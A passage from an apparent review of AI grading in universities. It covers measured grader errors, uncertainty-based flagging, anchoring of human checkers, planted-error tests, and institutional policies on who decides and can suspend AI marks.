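- He revised three more of his own marks, for reasons unrelated to Claude's, on a drawing with the right shape in the wrong plane.
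- He overrode seven of Claude's marks.
- He confirmed one of his own marks, which was lower than Claude's.

The last item changed nothing, and the paper elsewhere gives the total as 14, so the exact count is unclear. But both the AI and the markers clearly made errors. Claude had given five of the seven overridden marks for words such as "smooth" and "rough" in answers that never explained the idea behind them. It gave another to a student who had circled the right option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one, although it read the same kind of correction properly elsewhere on that student's paper.

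AlGhamdi made these decisions alone and could see both marks. Eight of the 11 changes to his own marks brought them into line with Claude's, either because Claude was right or because its marks influenced him. He also calculated the agreement statistics after making the adjustments, so they somewhat overstate how closely he and Claude originally agreed.

Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, worked on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university exam in quantum mechanics. In the first round, the AI totals correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, but 13% of the 7,058 marks for individual question parts were more than one point out. The larger disagreements had recurring causes:

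- The AI gave partial credit to worthless answers that contained plausible symbols, text, tables or diagrams.
- It gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer when the reasoning was seriously wrong.
- It applied the rules on errors carried forward from an earlier step differently from the examiners.
- It overlooked a required feature of a diagram, such as a label or the curvature of a line.
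- In experimental work, it had difficulty judging whether the data, graph, uncertainty and conclusion supported one another.
- It occasionally awarded smaller fractions of a mark than the exam allowed.

The list contains no marker errors because Pathak and colleagues used the official marks as their standard. A second examiner had checked those marks and students had been able to question them, so many mistakes had probably been corrected. Without a separate re-marking, the researchers could not identify any that remained.

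### Using uncertainty to choose answers for review

Inspecting 30 answers can show what is wrong with a question, but it won't find every wrong mark. Several research groups have tried using the AI grader's uncertainty to select answers for people to read.

One method is to have the AI mark each answer several times and send the answer to a person if too few of the marks agree. For example, if 13 of 20 runs give an answer three marks, the certainty is 65%, and with a threshold of 70% the answer goes to a person. This can only catch mistakes that vary between runs. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide five times whether each science answer met a criterion. The five verdicts were unanimous 89.5% of the time, but the majority verdict was right only about 75% of the time. In every 100 verdicts, about 25 were therefore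 wrong and 10.5 came from a split vote. Even if every split vote was wrong, at least 14.5 of the 25 errors, or 58%, were unanimous.

Asking the models to state their confidence cost a fifth as much and gave figures closer to their real accuracy. But stated confidence was still a weak guide to whether an individual verdict was correct. A correct verdict had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's confidence alone does not capture the uncertainty in ambiguous answers.

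Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, had more success at Stockholm University when they fine-tuned a small model on marked answers from a data mining course and calculated its confidence from the probability it gave to each possible mark. The table shows how many large errors they caught at three thresholds. It also shows the result of the confidence and review flags that Pathak and colleagues collected from GPT-5.5 on the final Olympiad stage. A large error is at least two marks in the Stockholm study and more than one point in the Olympiad study.

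| System | Sent to a person | Large errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| CHiLLER, threshold 0.45 | 19 of 180 answers (11%) | 8 of 12 |
| CHiLLER, threshold 0.50 | 29 of 180 answers (16%) | 9 of 12 |
| CHiLLER, threshold 0.60 | 53 of 180 answers (29%) | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 flags, Olympiad | 174 of 1,898 question parts (9%) | Roughly 60 of 150 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.50, flags caught nine of the 12 large errors in Stockholm, far more than the two or so expected in 29 answers picked at random. They still missed the other three, and about 60% of the large errors in the Olympiad. Because Stockholm had only 12 large errors, the true share caught there could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

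The method also saved little marking. When Raikote and colleagues set the confidence levels using earlier years' exams, the model was overconfident, so they used 796 marked answers from the current exam, which had 976 in total. Including the 29 flagged answers, a teacher would have marked 85% of the exam by hand. The method could save much more on a larger exam if the initial batch stayed the same size.

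Combining different models can expose errors that one model makes consistently. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested this on 46 students' answers in a programming course. When a single model gave a wrong mark, it often gave the same mark every time, or nearly every time, it graded the answer. An agreement threshold for human review, set on the first assignment, therefore missed too many of a single model's errors on the next four, but it worked well for a combination of three models. After human marks replaced the combination's marks for flagged answers, 84% to 91% of its assignment grades fell within the range given by the human markers. The combination typically saved 26% to 58% of the marking time, while single models sometimes saved more than 80%. These results are probably optimistic, because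 the replacement marks came from the same people whose marks were used as the standard.

In Dias and colleagues' study, disagreement between three runs of the AI gave no usable signal. The test was small, with only 95 assignments, but their alternative of deciding how much human review to do by the type of work is sensible. The AI marked essentially all 30 mock interviews lower than the human markers did, a pattern that can be spotted without a confidence threshold.

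Uncertainty flags are useful for deciding which answers to read first. The department also needs to check a random sample of unflagged answers, since only that will show how many errors the flags miss. The question-level test should not rely on flagged answers alone, because they are not typical.

### Revising the rubric, withdrawing the question or marking by hand

When a rubric omits a condition for credit or words one badly, the natural remedy is to revise it. One rubric in the programming course deducted a point from students who didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and the AI penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. After Korthals and colleagues reworded the rubric, wrong marks on that question fell from 45% to 14%, although the team had also changed the models.

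Pathak and colleagues rewrote the rubric for a three-point question about a quantum search algorithm. The original gave one point for a correct diagram and two for a detailed mathematical description. The new version listed five specific conditions. The average gap between AI and official marks fell from 1.1 points to 0.4, and exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%, though more than half of the marks still differed.

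A revision can also close the gap between the average AI and human marks without improving the marking. When Yeadon and colleagues showed language models example essays with marks, the average AI mark moved close to the human average, but the AI and human rankings of the scripts remained almost unrelated. The department should therefore test a new rubric on fresh answers and compare the rankings as well as the averages.

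Withdrawing the question from AI marking makes more sense when the AI cannot read or judge the work reliably. In AlGhamdi's exam, two runs a week apart gave the same mark on only five of 15 drawings, and the AI correctly explained the lost marks on only three of 11. He recommends that a person review every drawing. Withdrawal treats all students alike, and the marking time it requires is easy to predict. If an answer takes two minutes to mark, 240 answers take eight hours.

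If marks already awarded are wrong and the AI grader cannot be trusted to correct them, people need to re-mark every affected script. If the rubric was ambiguous, the department also has to check the human marks again, because they may be based on the reading it has rejected. If the question is faulty, re-marking may not solve the problem, and the department has to decide whether the question should count for anyone.

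### Re-marking some scripts or all of them

Suppose the department in the earlier example replaces the AI's marks with human ones only for the 60 answers it used to test the question. Those students gain 0.6 marks on average, while the other 180 keep AI marks that are just as harsh. The first group benefits only because the department happened to choose their scripts. Adding 0.6 marks to each of the other 180 answers would correct their average, but individual marks could still be wrong.

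Re-marking only the answers with the largest gaps is also unfair. Pathak and colleagues tried this on one eight-point Olympiad question, re-marking 72 of 350 answers with a clearer rubric. The average gap on those answers fell from 38% of the available points to 17%. The official results had already been released and did not change, so no student was affected. But in a live exam, the other 278 answers would still have marks from the old rubric, and two students who wrote the same thing could get different marks. The experiment probably also exaggerates the benefit of the clearer rubric, because answers chosen for their large gaps tend to have smaller gaps when re-marked, even with the same rubric. It also couldn't show whether the new wording would make correct marks wrong.

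Pathak and colleagues then ran a second full round, with new rubrics for three questions and instructions to mark page by page. Across all question parts, exact agreement rose from 63% to 70%, and the share of marks that differed by more than one point fell from 13% to 7%. In the quantum mechanics exam, course grades based on the AI's marks matched the official ones for 34 of 40 students, up from 26. The researchers say the gains need to be confirmed on a new exam, because they had studied disagreements on the same scripts before changing the instructions.

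Cost is rarely a good reason for an AI grader to re-mark only some answers. Raikote and colleagues estimate that one pass by GPT-5.4 over all 976 answers in the Stockholm exam would cost 58 cents. Human re-marking is much more expensive, so a department may have to limit it. It can do so fairly by choosing scripts according to what students wrote, such as every answer that uses a method missing from the rubric, or every multiple-choice answer with a crossing-out. It then has to search all the scripts for such answers and check a random sample of the rest for any it missed.

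AlGhamdi, for example, overrode marks because of the keyword fault on three of the 35 papers he had marked himself. At that rate, about two of the 25 papers that only Claude had marked would have the same fault. Rereading the two short affected parts on all 25 would take little time.

Korthals and colleagues recommend assigning human re-markers by question, so that a strict marker affects every re-marked answer to that question equally. They also warn that certain writing styles or languages might trigger more flags, which would subject some students to more scrutiny than others.

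It is best to finish all this before releasing the marks, so that the department can correct them up or down without lowering a result a student has already seen. If one student's later challenge reveals a fault in how a question was marked, the department should check every answer the fault could have affected, including those of students who never complained.

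## Do human checkers catch an AI grader's mistakes?

Human checkers correct some of an AI grader's mistakes but leave many in place, even when the right mark is easy to work out. They do better when they judge the work before seeing the AI's mark, but that takes about as long as ordinary marking.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to check a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. In one version, four were right, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested mark was three too low. In the other, one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the suggested mark was three too high. The researchers chose at random which version each teacher saw and whether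 to say that the 5 came from a colleague or an AI grader. The teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marks too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 3 marks too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

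When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was an estimated 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers (last column). The simple averages differ by 14%.

When the mark was too generous, the label had no clear effect, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Teachers left larger errors in generous marks than in harsh ones, whichever label they saw.

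The remaining errors are at least as worrying as the effect of the label. Although the answers were already marked right or wrong, the average remaining error was between 46% and 64% of the original three marks. Some of this may reflect teachers' own views about how much credit an answer deserves. No group marked the same work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how well the teachers would have done unaided.

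The difference between harsh and generous marks also needs to be replicated. The public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a planned comparison of the two labels among 600 teachers but doesn't mention the direction of the error. With both directions combined, the average remaining error is almost the same for the two labels (about 1.66 and 1.70). However, a test of whether the label's effect depended on the direction of the error was statistically significant.

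### Why teachers accepted harsh AI marks

After marking, the teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and how understandable the reasons for the mark were. For harsh marks, perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, which total more than 100% because the two overlap. Fairness, intent and understandable reasons did not clearly account for any of it. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

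That may be right, but in the same paper teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and generous marks, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. If teachers deferred more to the AI because they thought it was more able, they should have rated it higher. They also gave the ratings after the marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Megalokonomou herself says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust of AI didn't make the teachers more vigilant.

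The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities rather than science and mathematics, or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among the other teachers in each comparison. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some confidence intervals overlap. Still, university lecturers normally have postgraduate degrees, so there is no reason to assume that they would be more resistant to the label.

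### How far the results apply to universities

The wrong marks in the experiment resemble compression. AI graders in the study of three British universities undermarked Firsts, and the Greek teachers were less likely to correct this kind of harsh error if they thought an AI had made it.

In other ways, university marking is very different. Lecturers have no list showing which parts of an essay are right. They may have dozens of essays to check, a deadline, and a fluent explanation of each AI mark. Goulas and colleagues say such conditions could lead markers to rely more on the AI or to judge more independently. The teachers in the experiment also knew that no real student would be affected. Two more registered experiments should help. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* varies the context and explanations, and *Teacher Biases and AI* uses authentic student scripts.

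A trial at the University of Michigan, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), offers more direct evidence. Eleven teaching assistants gave feedback on economics essays by 354 students, with and without help from GPT-4o. The model judged whether each essay met about 35 rubric criteria. The assistants could reverse any of these judgements, and they reversed 11.3%. An expert who separately checked the same kind of AI judgement on 60 essays found 15.4% wrong. If the same error rate applied in the trial, the assistants missed at least about 27% of the model's errors, even if every reversal was correct. This estimate is rough because it depends on one expert's standard.

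The assistants said the AI was usually too strict. They said they preferred this because they found it easier to notice a criterion wrongly marked as missing than one wrongly marked as met. One said that if the AI called something good when it wasn't, "I might skip over something". This is consistent with the findings from Greece, where larger errors remained when the suggested mark was too generous.

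### Anchoring

Anchoring, the pull of a number already seen, also happens outside marking. People first asked whether the average temperature in Paris is above or below 35°C tend to estimate it higher than people who never saw that number. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* cites a meta-analysis of 2,131 results that found a large average effect of 0.88 standard deviations.

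For marking, a simple way to describe it is:

confirmed mark = own mark + pull × (AI mark − own mark)

Suppose a lecturer would have given an essay 75, but first sees an AI mark of 63. If the pull is 0.5, the confirmed mark is 75 + 0.5 × (63 − 75), or 69. The lecturer has corrected half of the gap and may feel that the check worked, but the student still misses the 70 needed for a First.

A lecturer may be right to move towards the AI's mark, since the AI may have noticed something the lecturer missed. Anchoring is a problem when lecturers move towards a wrong mark as readily as a right one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than a group who saw none. Tutors shown only the AI's answer were still wrong on 66% of these questions, compared with 76%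 for members of the public.

### The efficiency dilemma

If checkers have to read every script properly, the university pays for nearly as much marking as before. Williamson cites researchers who want a person to verify every AI mark but accept that this would "significantly" reduce the savings.

Jisc, which supports digital technology in British colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot in 2025 that required a person to oversee all AI marking and feedback. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* reports that the AI's feedback may steer educators without their noticing, and that they may only glance at the output before clicking "next". They may check so little because they adopted the tools to reduce their workload, and so expected to be able to trust the output to some extent.

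Jisc's evidence comes from meetings, feedback forms and conversations, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurred. But the concern is reasonable, because a 2,500-word essay takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A lecturer who confirms the mark after three minutes can't have read it all, and has mostly judged whether the AI's mark looks plausible. Checking 240 essays this way takes 12 hours, and in that time the lecturer could mark 36 of them properly at 20 minutes each.

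In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule, who works on the pilot, suggests aiming for richer and faster feedback for the same effort, instead of promising to save time. This aim is more realistic for essays. In the Michigan trial, students who received AI-assisted feedback improved their drafts more, but the assistants spent about as long on the work as they did without AI.

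### A mathematics course where checking saved time

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI grading saved time although a person checked every mark. GPT-5.1 graded short class tests at Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. It marked each handwritten answer five times, and the highest mark became the provisional one. A marker then saw the answer, all five marks and the model's reasons, and accepted or changed the provisional mark.

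In the timing study, six experienced markers graded 30 answers to each of six questions. Half started with AI assistance and half without, then they switched for a second round. Marking took 23% less time with the AI, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%. The paper's introduction gives a more conservative figure of 16%. AI-assisted marking was slower in two of the 12 comparisons, and in both, the marker used the AI in the first round.

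Agreement was also good. Without AI, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the two human markers ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the question. With AI assistance, QWK between a marker and the AI was between 0.79 and 0.91 in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the other comparison it was 0.50, on a question where both markers required a step that the rubric didn't mention.

Those markers had already seen the AI's marks, so anchoring may have raised the figures, as Vanhoyweghen and colleagues recognise. The manual condition provides cleaner evidence because its markers had not seen the AI's marks. They typically differed from the AI by one point out of ten, the same as they differed from each other. About 3% of comparisons between human and AI marks showed unusually large gaps. The study doesn't report what share of the AI's errors the checkers caught, so it is better evidence of time saved than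 of effective checking.

The workflow was practical because the answers were short enough to check at a glance and the checker had everything on one page. The rubrics also helped by dividing each solution into small steps, usually worth two or three points out of ten. The researchers found no level of disagreement between the five AI marks that reliably identified errors, so people had to check all the answers.

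The saving doesn't account for the time spent preparing and repeatedly revising those rubrics. On 240 answers that take eight hours to mark, a 23% reduction saves less than two hours. Writing a good rubric could easily take longer than that, in which case the university would save time only by reusing it.

The stakes were also very low, because all six tests together could add at most one point to an exam mark out of 20. If the 12 questions counted equally, an error of three points out of ten on one of them would change the final result by 0.025 points. By contrast, a 12-mark error on an essay worth half a module changes the module mark by six marks. The results support using this kind of review for short, structured quizzes, but they provide little evidence about whether it would protect students on an essay.

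### Comparing ways to organise the review

The table gives the approximate staff time for 240 essays, assuming 20 minutes to mark each essay (80 hours in total) and two minutes to compare two marks.

| Review design | Staff time | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mark first, three-minute check | 12 hours | Absurd marks and wrong files | Plausible but wrong marks |
| AI mark first, full reading | Up to 80 hours | Clear errors | Errors that anchoring makes acceptable |
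| Marker's notes and mark first, then the AI's | About 88 hours, less any time saved on feedback | AI errors and some of the marker's own slips | Errors that both make |
| Independent marks, with another reading for large gaps | About 100 hours | Large errors by either side | Shared errors and gaps below the limit |
| AI marks everything, people mark 36 essays blind | 12 hours | General harshness or generosity | Most individual errors |

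Jisc favours "dual marking", in which educators make notes on the work before they see the AI's feedback. The educator concentrates on the overall quality and the most notable features, while the AI checks the work against the criteria and drafts detailed feedback. Notes alone may not prevent anchoring, though, because a marker who has written "strong argument, thin evidence" could still accept a suggested mark of either 62 or 72. The marker should also record a provisional mark before seeing the AI's output, and the software should keep it alongside any later change.

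*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a field experiment in which teaching assistants saw the AI's draft feedback only after they had finished grading. This prevents the draft from influencing the original grade while still giving assistants most of the help with writing feedback.

Fully independent marks give the clearest comparison. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* describes a "shadow marking" pilot in which educators and an AI system assessed the same anonymised work in parallel. The University of Cambridge (2026) suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes" and having a person review the work further when the marks differ widely. If the differences between AI and human marks average zero and have a standard deviation of 7, about 15% of essays will have a gap of more than ten marks. Reading those 37 of the 240 essays again would take 12 hours, so this design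 can improve marking but can't reduce its cost.

Sample checks provide a real human judgement with the least human marking, but only for the essays in the sample. Williamson also describes an option with even less marking, in which experts only monitor the statistics. They could notice a sudden change in the average mark, but not an unfair mark for one student.

For essays that count towards a degree, it is probably best for human markers to record their judgement before seeing the AI's mark, if the university can afford to have someone read every script. A quick check of the AI's marks is harder to defend, because it looks like a review of every essay but has few of the benefits. For low-stakes quizzes with detailed rubrics, showing markers the AI's mark first can be reasonable, as long as the university tests whether they notice the AI's mistakes.

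### Testing the checkers

The most direct test is to plant errors. A colleague takes old scripts with agreed marks, gives some of them false AI marks with plausible explanations, and mixes them into the checkers' normal work. The false marks should include harsh marks on strong scripts and generous marks on weak ones. Other old scripts should keep their agreed marks, so that the test also reveals checkers who change marks unnecessarily. Staff should know about the tests but not which scripts they use, and no planted mark may reach a student's record.

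A checker who moves a mark slightly hasn't necessarily corrected it, so the department should measure how much of the error remains:

share of error remaining = (confirmed mark − agreed mark) ÷ (planted mark − agreed mark)

If the agreed mark is 72, the planted mark is 62 and the checker confirms 67, half of the error remains. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often checkers correct errors. If they fully correct 24 of 30 planted errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

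Blind re-marking tests how well checkers correct the AI's real mistakes. Other markers read a random sample of confirmed scripts without seeing either the AI's mark or the confirmed one. Suppose one blind marker picks out the strongest scripts, which average 70 from a second blind marker, 61 from the AI and 65 after checking. The checkers have then restored four of the nine missing marks. The second marker is needed because the first may have picked some scripts after marking them too generously, and using those marks would exaggerate the AI's error.

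Blind marking takes a lot of staff time. In *Marking the markers*, six academics spent three days, at about six hours a day, on 25 first-year bioscience essays whose original marks they couldn't see. That is about 108 hours in total. A department needs only one or two blind markers per essay for a routine test. At 20 minutes per mark, two blind marks for each of 40 essays take about 27 hours.

Override rates cost almost nothing to collect, because the software can record every change a checker makes. But they are hard to interpret:

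override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct marks changed

A low override rate, the share of the AI's marks that checkers change, can mean an accurate AI grader or inattentive checkers. Suppose the checkers never change a correct mark. The override rate is 5% if the AI is wrong on 5% of scripts and they catch every error, but also if it is wrong on 20% and they catch only a quarter of the errors. A high rate doesn't prove that the checking is good either, since some changes may replace correct marks with wrong ones.

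In the Michigan trial, teaching assistants reversed about 4.6 AI judgements per essay on the first assignment but only 0.7 on the second. The instructors thought the second assignment had clearer rubrics, which could have made the AI more accurate. But the assistants had also swapped groups between assignments, so different people were checking the AI. Without separate accuracy figures for the two assignments, the override rates can't show whether the AI improved or the checking got worse.

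If the tests show that checkers miss too much, a reminder to be careful may not be enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment on a classification task unrelated to marking, in which 93% of people warned about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who weren't warned. But noticing that errors exist is easier than correcting a particular one. Megalokonomou argues that training should show people how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, and planted errors could provide examples.

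Checkers also need to keep marking some work without AI. Williamson warns that replacing human markers could reduce the education system's assessment expertise, which would leave fewer people able to recognise an AI grader's mistakes.

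## Who should have the final say over a mark?

A checker who spots a wrong AI mark can correct it only if the university has given them that power. Universities with rules on AI graders generally promise that a human has the final say, but they differ on what the AI may do before then and often don't make clear which human decides.

### Universities that ban AI marks

Singapore Management University (SMU) doesn't let staff use AI to grade summative assessments, which count towards a final result. One reason given in SMU's *AI-Assisted Grading* is that current tools may miss originality or the kind of reasoning a discipline expects, and may favour conventional answers. Staff can try AI on drafts and practice exercises, and SMU asks them to tell its teaching centre when they do. The ban could change, because a working group is still finalising its recommendations.

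The University of Sydney sets a broader ban in *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?* Staff may not use AI to derive or determine a summative mark "at any stage", and a human marker has to write the first version of the feedback. AI can mark practice work if students have given informed consent and staff regularly review the marks.

A ban makes responsibility clear. Sydney, for example, holds its human markers "100% responsible" for every mark. But a ban is hard to enforce, because a mark in a spreadsheet looks the same whether a lecturer or a chatbot chose it. It can also rule out uses that help students. When Rayed AlGhamdi compared his exam marks with Claude's, he raised eight of his marks. Sydney's wording would probably forbid that, even though he made every decision himself.

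### Universities that allow AI with human review

The London School of Economics (LSE) forbids AI-generated marking, but Gordon and Walker allow some AI help with moderation. Before a moderation meeting, a course convenor can use an AI tool to analyse the markers' anonymous comments and identify the criteria they interpreted most differently. The academics then discuss sample scripts as usual and make all the decisions.

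The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback* (May 2026) requires a human subject expert to read the student's work and approve any AI output before release. Most of the permitted uses concern feedback, such as adjusting its tone or matching a marker's notes to the criteria. Exeter also requires everyone marking the same assessment to use AI consistently, so that a student's treatment doesn't depend on who marks the script.

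The University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* is more permissive. Staff can use an AI tool to assess written answers against a rubric, but they must review its output and may not rely on the tool alone to allocate marks. Students can opt out and have only staff judge their work.

The University of Utah allows AI to suggest preliminary scores but not to be "the sole or final authority" or the "primary or exclusive grading mechanism". The word "primary" is difficult to interpret. If an AI grader proposes a mark for every script and the instructor changes one in 20, the instructor keeps final authority, but the AI has arguably done most of the grading.

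Since September 2024, the University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* has let staff use AI to support grading and moderation. External examiners should see samples of work that counts towards a degree, together with the marks. This gives people outside the university a chance to notice problems. Problems would be easier to notice if the samples also included the AI's output, because a final mark of 64 doesn't show whether the marker chose it or accepted it from the AI.

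| University | May AI propose a mark that counts? | Who permits staff to use it? | Who decides the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMU | No | Nobody | Instructor |
| University of Sydney | No | Nobody | Human markers |
| LSE | Unclear, but none of its examples include this | No named person, but staff should use approved tools | Academic staff |
| University of Exeter | Not among the listed uses | Departmental director of education | Human subject expert |
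| University of Melbourne | Yes, if staff review it | Faculty's associate dean for teaching | Academic staff |
| University of Utah | Yes, as a preliminary suggestion | Instructors choose, but only from approved tools | Instructor |
| University of Birmingham | Unclear, though AI may "support" grading | College director of education | Academic staff |

### Universities without firm rules

Imperial College London encourages staff to experiment with AI. *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026), an article in the student newspaper Felix, reports that Imperial has no enforceable rules on when staff may use AI in marking or how they must tell students about it.

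Robert Chatley, a lecturer at Imperial, has used a language model to assess weekly coding exercises on a compulsory second-year module with about 230 students. The model checks each program against a detailed rubric, and an ordinary algorithm turns the results into a mark, which counts for a small part of the module. Students get feedback within three working days. Chatley compared the tool's output with human feedback from previous years and found that the tool was usually right where the two differed significantly. He was judging his own system, so a blind comparison would be more convincing.

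In an arrangement like this, the lecturer decides how the marking works, but unless someone reads the code, the model's output in effect determines each student's mark. It is up to the university to decide whether that is acceptable for a small part of a module, and Imperial has largely left the decision to individual lecturers.

Many British universities appear to have done the same. The Centre for AI in Education's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025), an analysis from Loughborough University, looked at public guidance for staff at 16 UK universities and found four types of policy:

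- One university effectively kept AI out of marking and feedback.
- Four allowed some AI support under conditions such as human review or prior approval.
- Eight offered principles or advice on designing assessments, without detailed rules for marking and feedback.
- Three were silent or ambiguous.

Eleven of the 16 gave staff no detailed rule, though the sample is small and some of the guidance may have changed since. Without a detailed rule, staff have to decide for themselves what to do, so one lecturer may avoid a permitted tool while a colleague on the next module uses it to suggest marks.

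The Centre for AI in Education recommends stating what AI may do at each main decision in assessment, perhaps in a short decision tree. It calls its approach "Right-Human-in-the-Loop", meaning that the right person must have authority at the right point. This is more useful than a general promise of human oversight, which a university could meet by having an administrator look briefly at a spreadsheet.

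### Ofqual's rule for school qualifications

School and vocational qualifications in England have a stricter rule. In September 2023, the regulator Ofqual told the organisations that award them that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) said that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or not transparent enough. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from one of those organisations, traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person".

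Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces the announcement.

It is unclear whether AI is the "sole" marker when a person confirms every AI mark without reading the answers. Williamson goes further, saying that AI as the "sole or primary marker" would not comply, but she leaves open how much human involvement would count as meaningful oversight. Ofqual is more open to using AI to check human marking.

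The rule doesn't cover university degrees. A 16-year-old's history exam therefore has a protection that a final-year history essay may lack, if the university has no rule of its own. (Data protection and AI laws may impose other duties.)

### The powers behind "final authority"

A university can give a lecturer "final authority" over marks without deciding who can approve the AI grader or switch it off. Even Westminster's ordinary procedure divides power over marks between the marker, the moderator and the board of examiners. The table lists these powers separately and suggests who should hold each one for work that counts towards a degree.

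| Power | Who should hold it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the AI grader for a particular use | Faculty's director of education | Local trial results by mark band and student group, the plan for human review, and the IT department's security report |
| Propose a mark | Marker or approved AI grader | The complete script, the question and the rubric |
| Fix the mark | Marker who has read the script, with the module leader or instructor of record accountable | The script first, then the AI's mark and reasons |
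| Moderate the marking | Colleague who did not mark the scripts | A sample showing AI marks and final marks, plus some blind human marks |
| Confirm the marks | Board of examiners | The spread of marks compared with earlier years, the reports of the moderator and external examiner, and any unresolved faults |
| Change a mark on appeal | Academic who had no part in the original mark | The script without earlier marks, then the full marking record |
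| Suspend the AI grader | Module leader, with only the director of education able to restart it | Reference-set results, control charts, and reports of faults from markers or students |

The module leader should be able to suspend an AI grader without asking permission, because the director who approved it may be reluctant to admit that approving it was a mistake. The suspension also has to cover marks that the grader has proposed but nobody has released. Restarting the grader is less urgent and can wait until someone has looked at the evidence.

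Small departments may not have seven people available. One lecturer can reasonably set marks and suspend the AI grader, but shouldn't moderate those marks or decide an appeal against them. American universities without boards of examiners can have a department chair confirm marks, although this would be new at some of them. Under Fresno State's *Policy and Procedures on Assignment of Grades*, for example, the instructor of record assigns grades and the chair steps in only in exceptional cases, such as when the instructor can't assign them.

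### Teaching assistants

Utah allows either the instructor of record or a "designated grader", who could be a teaching assistant, to review AI marks. Teaching or grading assistants already do much of the undergraduate grading in the United States, according to *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education*, a white paper from California State University Channel Islands (Flores, Cline and colleagues, 2026).

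A teaching assistant may confirm an AI grader's proposed mark expecting the instructor to check it later, and the instructor may then sign it assuming the assistant already has. To avoid this, the university can record who read each script.

Assistants also need the power to change an AI mark without asking first. If they must justify every change to the instructor but can accept a mark with one click, accepting will be easier. The instructor can re-mark a sample of both accepted and changed marks and, as Minnesota already requires, remains accountable for every mark.

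### IT departments and vendors

IT staff shouldn't approve an AI grader for marking, because they can check whether a supplier stores student work securely but can't judge whether 63 is a fair mark for an excellent essay. At Exeter, a tool normally needs security clearance, and the departmental director of education must also agree to its use in marking and feedback. IT staff should still be able to shut down a grader after a security breach, and they should warn module leaders about updates.

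Vendors complicate this by adding AI to software that universities already have. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) notes that learning platform suppliers are advertising built-in AI grading tools. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that RM is adding AI marking to its platform, alongside human involvement.

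Melbourne's staff need no approval for tools already in the university's software suite, such as Gradescope. If a supplier added AI-proposed marks to one of those tools, a lecturer could easily assume that the exemption still applied. The university can prevent this by approving particular uses instead of products. Using AI to propose marks for final-year essays, for example, would then need permission whatever the software.

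A vendor may also influence marks through default settings. In the Stockholm University study, raising the confidence threshold nearly doubled the number of answers sent to a person. Whoever sets that threshold decides which students get a human reader, so the academic who approved the AI grader should set it.

### Instructor or university?

Instructors and universities in North America argued about who has the final say over a grade long before AI graders. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) treats grading as a faculty responsibility and argues that only people with teaching experience can fully assess whether an instructor has graded unfairly. On this view, faculty colleagues may review a disputed grade, but an administrator shouldn't simply replace it. *Academic Freedom in the Assignment of Student Grades*, a policy statement from the Canadian Association of University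 Teachers (CAUT), gives the instructor "sole authority" to assign grades, subject to the university's official appeal procedures.

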